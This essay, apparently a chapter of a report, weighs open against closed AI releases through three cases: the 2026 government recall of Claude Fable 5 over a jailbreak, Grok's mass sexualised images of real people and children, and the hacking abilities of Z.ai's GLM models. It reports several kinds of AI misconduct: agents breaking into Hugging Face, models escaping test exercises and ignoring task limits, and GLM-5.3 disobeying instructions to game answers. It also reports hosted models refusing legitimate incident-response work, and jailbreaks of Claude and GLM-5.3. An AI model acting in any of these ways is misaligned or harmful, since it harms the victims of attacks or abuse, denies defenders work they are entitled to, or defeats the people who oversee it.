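Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter about both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

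The letter required Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, unless it obtained a licence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

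Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers but left its other models running.

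Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to other companies, they could hardly release anything new. In its own tests, several less capable models matched what Fable had done in Amazon's report. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of the open-weight Kimi K3.

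Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. If the conclusion is right, though, withdrawing Fable removed little of the risk that worried the government, because an attacker could have switched to one of the other models. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), thought a ban could at best delay the problem briefly, since open models were less than a year behind. The government still had some reason to be wary, because Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a much broader jailbreak.

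The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Commerce acted under export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad and let the department tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. It has often sent such letters about chip sales to specific parties in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality.

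Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The user never receives the weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The department could reply that foreign labs can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules do not count merely potential access to a technology as releasing it.

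A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on similar grounds. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic had already complied, so none of these doubts slowed the recall.

### The terms of return

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

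Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on July 1 through its own services, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other Mythos partners, including those abroad.

Before Fable came back, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Every Fable user got the classifier, whether or not they wanted it.

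Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to quickly share information about serious jailbreaks. It committed staff and computing power to joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One proposed criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low on that criterion, if Anthropic's tests were sound.

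### What the interruption cost

The loudest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had nearly 150 signatories, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They said the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", as quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also cut off defenders working for America's international partners.

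It is hard to say how much their work suffered. Fable had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. The partners with access to Mythos 5 probably lost more, because Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model.

The damage to trust may last longer. Fortune (2026) argued that the order had made customers, especially in Europe, realise that it might be unwise to rely on American frontier models for anything essential. American companies were also talking more about open models as a fallback.

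This supports the July 24 letter's warning about single points of failure better than the Hugging Face break-in does, because OpenAI's customers did not lose access to their models in the break-in. Willison thought it was reasonable, after what had happened to Fable, for the companies behind the letter to worry that the government would restrict open-weight models too.

The order also raised the question of who should be able to trigger a recall. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. Some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. The public evidence doesn't settle this, but a private letter without detailed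 reasons makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process would make arbitrary orders less likely, but customers would still depend on a model that someone else can turn off.

If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could not have removed copies already downloaded. Defenders could have kept using the model, but so could attackers, and they would not have needed a jailbreak. A recall that stops attackers also cuts off defenders unless the provider can tell them apart, and in June Anthropic had to act before it could even sort its users by nationality.

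### Holding a model back

Withholding a model before launch avoids much of this disruption, because no customers depend on it yet. In an essay on November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. Anthropic had found the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

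The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which is also in the essay. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay.

An open-weight developer can also wait before publishing, as Z.ai has done. But only a developer that keeps the weights private can release a model, discover that the classifiers are still too weak, and withdraw it.

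The pause has weaknesses as a safeguard. Anthropic itself decides when the classifiers are good enough, and a pause on general release doesn't stop internal testing, where the worst incidents of the summer began. The limit on employees' use addresses that danger more directly. Amodei describes these delays as costly, and a competitor may gain customers during them. But investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

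### Harm already done and stolen weights

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the effects of its earlier use. OpenAI could give people a less flattering version of GPT-4o, but it couldn't reverse decisions they had made on the old version's advice. Anyone who used Fable to find a software flaw between June 9 and June 12 still knew about the flaw after Anthropic withdrew the model.

A recall also depends on someone noticing the problem. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to ordinary users, who complained within days. A model quietly attacking another company is much harder to notice. OpenAI restricted access to the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in more than a week after the harm.

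If someone steals a model's weights, the provider cannot recall the stolen copy. Shutting down the hosted version would cut off paying customers, but the thief could still use the model.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that is only limited reassurance a year later. A thief has good reason to keep quiet, and a company may not know that someone has copied its weights, or may not want to admit it.

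Anthropic is at least acting as though theft is a serious possibility. Nolan reports that it has tightened internal security to make its models harder to steal, and that the six-week delay in training is partly meant to protect the weights better. That makes sense, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, even if the company never releases the model.

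## Sexual images made with Grok and with open image models

OpenAI and Anthropic each changed or withdrew a model quickly once they had a reason to. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the same power over its chatbot Grok in January 2026, but took about two weeks to stop it from digitally undressing people in images it posted publicly on X, the social network xAI owns. People had been making similar images with open-weight image models for years, so the same harm can be compared under both kinds of release.

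### What open image models made easier

People were making fake nude pictures of women long before generative AI. Some used Photoshop, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images with fairly basic machine learning. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used these older tools as a baseline for assessing how much risk open models had added.

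For sexual images of real people, they concluded that open models had added considerable risk. By early 2024, people had spent about two years making vast numbers of such images with open-weight generators like Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture. Users could fine-tune a model to produce sexual images of a particular woman. Once someone shared that version, others could use it without the skill needed to make such images in Photoshop.

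Users could easily bypass any guardrails, and many of these models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

Kapoor and colleagues thought open models had added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with one, and they expected defenders to benefit from the same tools. They wrote before AI agents could break into companies, so their judgment about hacking is out of date. But their point about defenders still helps explain why sexual images are such a hard case for supporters of open weights. A company can use an open model to find and fix its own security flaws, but being able to run Stable Diffusion doesn't help a woman whose photo someone has altered.

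They worried that AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm the police, presumably because officers have to work out which pictures show a real child in danger. They reviewed seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete as evidence of added risk. A 2023 study of AI-generated child abuse material by Thiel and colleagues was among the more thorough because it at least partly covered every step of the review's assessment.

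Kapoor and colleagues called their analysis preliminary. They cited real incidents but did not estimate what share of all such images came from open models, so their conclusion rests mostly on reasoning about how the tools work. Tools that are easier to use very probably lead to more abuse, but the size of the increase was a guess in 2024 and largely still is.

They thought it more promising to target the specially fine-tuned models and the sites that distribute them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share customised image models, banned content depicting real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites the news site 404 Media, which called the ban a major blow to this kind of pornography.

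### Forums and websites in 2026

As the tools have spread, the victims have shifted from celebrities towards ordinary people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes this shift in explicit images on 4chan, an anonymous forum, which it examined using software that detects both fully synthetic pictures and real photos with parts of the body altered. It links the growing threat to the Stable Diffusion family and to video generators such as Wan. Earlier research had overlooked the shift, partly because pictures of ordinary people circulate less widely and get little public attention.

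Many abusers use "nudifier" websites, which generate a nude image from an uploaded photo, and never download a model. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reported that the ten most-visited of these sites attracted more than 38 million visits in October. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photo, to avoid using a real person's picture. None of the sites rejected the photo because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free.

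At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Alibaba can't cut off a website that runs its own copy, but the site's operator could refuse requests, and the mainstream companies that keep such sites online, including Cloudflare and Google, could stop serving them. The authorities therefore have more ways to intervene than if every user ran a private copy. But open weights also allow an operator with no interest in preventing abuse to run a large public service.

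### What Grok allowed on X

xAI had been selling sexual content for months before the scandal. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok, intended for material that most chatbots refuse to produce, according to TechSpot. There had been an earlier warning too, because 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in public on X.

At the end of December, X users began asking Grok's public account to edit photos of real people. On request, Grok would put a woman in a bikini or a sexual pose and post the result on X. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Not all of these images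 were sexual.

The targets included musicians, influencers and ordinary users. Some requests seem to have been meant purely to humiliate. Indicator reported that Grok agreed to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor.

### Counting the images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It used AI-assisted analysis to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. It judged 12,995 to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 230 in the total, so CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

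Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for *The New York Times*. The research group AI Forensics had published an early estimate on January 5 in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Estimate | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000, December 29 to January 8 | 65% sexualised, including 0.5% showing likely children |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, January 1 to 7 | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
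| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

The percentages differ partly because the sources define sexualised images differently. CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That definition does not require a real person or a lack of consent, so the 3 million figure is not a count of non-consensual nudes.

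The estimate for children is less certain than the overall one because it is based on 101 images. Sampling error alone could plausibly put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This treats the estimate as a minimum, and some images that met CCDH's definition may not have been illegal.

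Musk has sued CCDH over earlier research, so some people will distrust its figures. But the newspaper used a different method and still arrived at 1.8 million sexualised images of women, so there is little doubt about the general scale.

For comparison, Conger and colleagues mention Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A pornographic video is usually worse than a bikini picture, so the counts aren't directly comparable. The comparison also leaves out everything people make with open models and don't share.

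### Two weeks of restrictions

X first restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying users on January 8 or 9. The number of images fell significantly. But paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images, and the web version still produced graphic images for free, according to Futurism. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images on X. A commentary in Lawfare criticised Musk for charging for the feature instead of taking it offline until it had better guardrails.

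On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user in any country. It also promised to block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

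The restrictions on Grok's X account did not cover its separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection body, had found that people were using the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

X was also slow to remove what Grok had posted. The Scottish magazine Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on January 15.

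The problem continued after January. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the platform in June. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

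### What regulators have done

Britain and the European Union both opened investigations in January, and neither had reached a decision by early December. Ofcom, the British regulator, began on January 12. In October it dropped several questions about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). As of that update, it had not yet issued provisional findings. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site.

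Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that British law limits what the regulator can do about standalone chatbots. X's January restrictions did not apply to the standalone Grok app.

The EU is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the network, and whether it did enough to reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the investigation on January 26. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. If the Commission lets platforms leave their own chatbots out of these reports, the reports will be of little use.

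Grok kept operating in the United States with limited government intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

A new EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material took effect on December 2. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the first day, Mantzarlis and Shultz could still open nine of the ten biggest nudifier sites in Germany and Italy. This first-day result is weak evidence of how well the ban will work in the long run. The sites' main precaution seems to be asking users to confirm that they have consent.

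The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This requirement is fairly clear for Grok but less clear for someone who publishes the weights of an image model, if it applies to them at all, since users can remove a filter. Such a publisher might have to leave sexual images out of the training data.

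### How the harm spreads

A determined person with an open image model can make sexual images of someone in private for as long as they keep the file. The victim may never learn that the images exist unless their maker posts them or uses them for blackmail.

Grok required much less determination because users could make the request on a network they were already using. Grok published the result there, where the victim and everyone else could see it. This publicity made the abuse worse, but it also exposed it to journalists and regulators within days. The same pictures made at home with Stable Diffusion would not have appeared in any of the January estimates.

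The incident was partly third-party misuse, because users asked for the images. But Grok's own account posted them, so xAI was also responsible. X understated xAI's role when it told users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

Publishing the weights of Grok's image editor would not have prevented the flood of images, because the flood depended on Grok's connection to X. But it would have let people keep using the editor without restrictions after January 14. The added risk would depend on how much better Grok was than the open models that nudifier sites already use, and none of the estimates of Grok's output measure that.

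### The case for closure when the developer doesn't act

Screening worked reasonably well once X switched it on, since Grok stopped fulfilling most bikini requests. 404 Media reported in January that members of a Telegram channel kept finding ways around Grok's safeguards. But the larger gaps came from X's decisions about what to block and where.

Monitoring Grok's images should have been unusually easy, because they were on a public feed that outside researchers could sample. OpenAI, by contrast, took about a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. AI Forensics published its findings three or four days before X introduced its first restriction, so X almost certainly had the information before it acted.

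X was also able to change its hosted product, and one change sharply reduced the number of images. But X released the feature widely and narrowed access afterwards, the opposite of a staged release. Keeping the weights closed also prevented people from training away Grok's safeguards, though Grok had few at first.

xAI therefore had most of the controls that supporters of closure describe, and the incident is mainly evidence about its willingness to use them. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. On January 6, X's head of product announced that the network had just had its highest engagement ever. The announcement didn't mention the images, and other news may have contributed, but a company in that position had an obvious commercial reason to wait.

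A closed product at least gives governments a company to pressure. X announced its main restriction two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The timing doesn't prove that the investigation caused the restriction, but the threat of large fines probably helped. Regulators have no similar way to remove Stable Diffusion from people's laptops. They can act against the websites and the people who share the images, but this is slower and leaves the model available to the next operator.

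## Z.ai's GLM models in the hands of defenders and attackers

People who defend computer systems can use an open model to do so, unlike the victims of fake nudes. Hugging Face used one in July 2026 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

Hugging Face staff wanted AI to help them make sense of a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. In its account of the incident, the company complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

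The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had published the model's weights a month earlier. Agents using the model reconstructed the order of events, worked out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the attacker's data and the exposed credentials never left Hugging Face's systems.

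Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company had also used the Chinese model to detect the attack. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the later analysis. So the refusals hampered the investigation, but there is no sign that they helped the agents break in or keep their access.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, took the episode as proof that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". He saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion, even though its business depends on open models. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

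Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went somewhat further when he spoke to Forlini. He said a company in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said.

Hugging Face wasn't the only defender to run into this. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a piece of software called OpenWorker for flaws. Two cases don't show how often this happens. The models refuse because a search for flaws looks much the same whether the person asking wants to fix them or exploit them. The Chinese spies of September 2025 got past Claude's refusals by posing as security firms.

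### Vetted access for defenders

Closed developers respond to this problem by checking who a defender is and then providing a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Vetted access can work very well for those who get it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The provider can also cut off a partner that turns out to be an impostor.

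Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, said that some providers offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Hall reports her view in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* and adds that open models offer another option. Providers have good reason to be stricter with people who want to study attacks, but defenders rely on that research to learn what attackers will soon be able to do.

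It is unclear how long approval usually takes. OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to go from one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of machines, so a company that applies after spotting an intruder will probably hear back too late. In practice, defenders have to register before they need access, and small companies that don't expect an attack are least likely to do so. Providers could reduce the problem by approving incident-response firms in advance, so that a victim could call one in.

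Even with vetted access, Hugging Face would still have had to send its logs, including working credentials, to an outside provider. If that provider had been OpenAI, Hugging Face would have been giving its evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it, before either company knew this.

### How far behind the open models are

GLM-5.2 was good enough to help Hugging Face. How much its release also helped attackers depends partly on how it compares with the other models they could get.

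The UK AI Security Institute estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were an estimated four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

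The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. They range from tasks a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to tasks that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. Only eight of the 70 tasks were expert-level, so the test probably measures ordinary skill better than expert skill.

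The higher figure comes from long simulated attacks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a fictional company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

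These simulations have no defenders trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one is easier than breaking into a well-run company. AISI also has fewer simulations than short tasks and gives them less weight.

The open models were much cheaper. An attack run of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimates that the same run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

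These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but someone who runs a private copy pays for hardware instead. GLM-5.2 needs a lot of hardware. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model on rented data-centre chips, a setup that many small companies and petty criminals would struggle to match.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined results from several tests and put the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which agrees closely with the lower British estimate. One test, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. Another test uses 285 difficult capture-the-flag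 puzzles. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of them and GPT-5.5 about 70%.

GLM-5.2 may have been closer to the best models at defensive work than at building attacks. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that it matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It was noticeably weaker at turning flaws into working attacks. That is better for defenders than the reverse, although attackers also need to find flaws.

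Graphistry's researchers suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If the researchers were right, the American companies behind those two models indirectly helped build the model that Hugging Face turned to when hosted models refused.

A gap of four to seven months probably understates what the release gave attackers, because CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and a criminal with an ordinary account doesn't get that version. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. A slightly weaker model that does the work is more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses, as it was to Hugging Face.

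### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by having it practice in controlled environments. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable, and would test and strengthen the safety controls during that time. Only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

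Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws on the CyberGym test, and ranked behind only those two on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai tested. It also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in the Linux kernel.

Z.ai presented the launch as help for defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai also argued that small security teams should have such tools and that a few closed developers shouldn't control them. Open weights directly address the weakness of vetted access, because anyone can download them without a company's approval.

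Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

So the two weeks could do little to make the published model permanently safer. They were more useful as a head start, because the partners could look for flaws before everyone else had the same tool. But two weeks is very short for that, because after someone finds a flaw, developers have to write and test a fix, and users have to install it. Glasswing's partners had several months with Mythos Preview before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

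### What testers found

On September 29 Anthropic published its own assessment of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used techniques they described as simple to bypass the model's safeguards, and succeeded in 64 to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

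Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an incentive to publicise weak safeguards in a rival's product, but its main conclusion fits what others found. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, Irregular, the company that had built the exercises from which Claude models escaped, tested the model on 13 simulated attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them.

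It completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Irregular also found a problem for defenders. In one test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code it remembered from training to reach the right answer, even though Irregular had told it not to. This is a mild version of the behaviour behind the summer's break-ins, in which models ignored the limits of a task to finish it. A company that runs GLM-5.3 itself has to watch for this without a provider's help. Reading logs, as Hugging Face's agents did, is a fairly safe job for such a model, but letting it change live servers would be much riskier.

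The Japanese government's test of GLM-5.3 shows how easily a tester can underestimate an open-weight model. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran the model on ExploitBench, it scored only 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The institute then checked the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted an attack for scoring. After the testers changed three settings, mostly to do with how the model kept track of its earlier reasoning, the score rose to 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

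Four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported that advanced attack-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 was already available.

The next table puts ExploitBench results from the three governments on a common scale. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot published the model's weights (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)).

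| Model | Weights | US or joint UK–US test | Japanese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 61% (best of three attempts) | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | Not tested |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | Not tested |

The testers used different settings, so small differences mean little, but GLM-5.3 seems to be in the same range as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release in April. The change between July and October was also large. In the joint test, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.3 achieved it in seven of the 41 Japanese tasks.

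ExploitBench has important limits. It tests V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser, and the flaws it uses are public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen descriptions of them in training. This is a realistic worry because, in a separate test of finding flaws, Irregular found that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed.

In a test closer to a real attack, the research group Epoch AI asked whether GLM-5.3 could attack the current version of Firefox using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. The exploits could have let a malicious web page steal files from a visitor's computer.

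Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project. They spent about as much on Chrome and failed. Mozilla fixed one of the flaws involved on October 27, after Epoch AI reported it.

The researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, and none of the providers, including Z.ai, stopped them. They had described the work as a security exercise, which a criminal could do just as easily. So this experiment would have succeeded even if Z.ai had kept the weights private and run the same service. The danger came from a capable model with weak screening, and publishing the weights only made that problem harder to correct.

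Epoch AI's index of hacking ability puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This is at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.2. The two groups used different tests, so comparing their results gives no good evidence that open models fell further behind over the summer, or that the gap was still closing.

### Warnings of disaster and the autumn of 2026

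The release of GLM-5.3 was a rare chance to check predictions about open weights. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the spread of abilities like the model's could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

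Others thought the danger had arrived before GLM-5.3. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expected criminals to use open-weight models to find unknown flaws and to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought the alliance believed that nobody could still keep these abilities out of the wrong hands.

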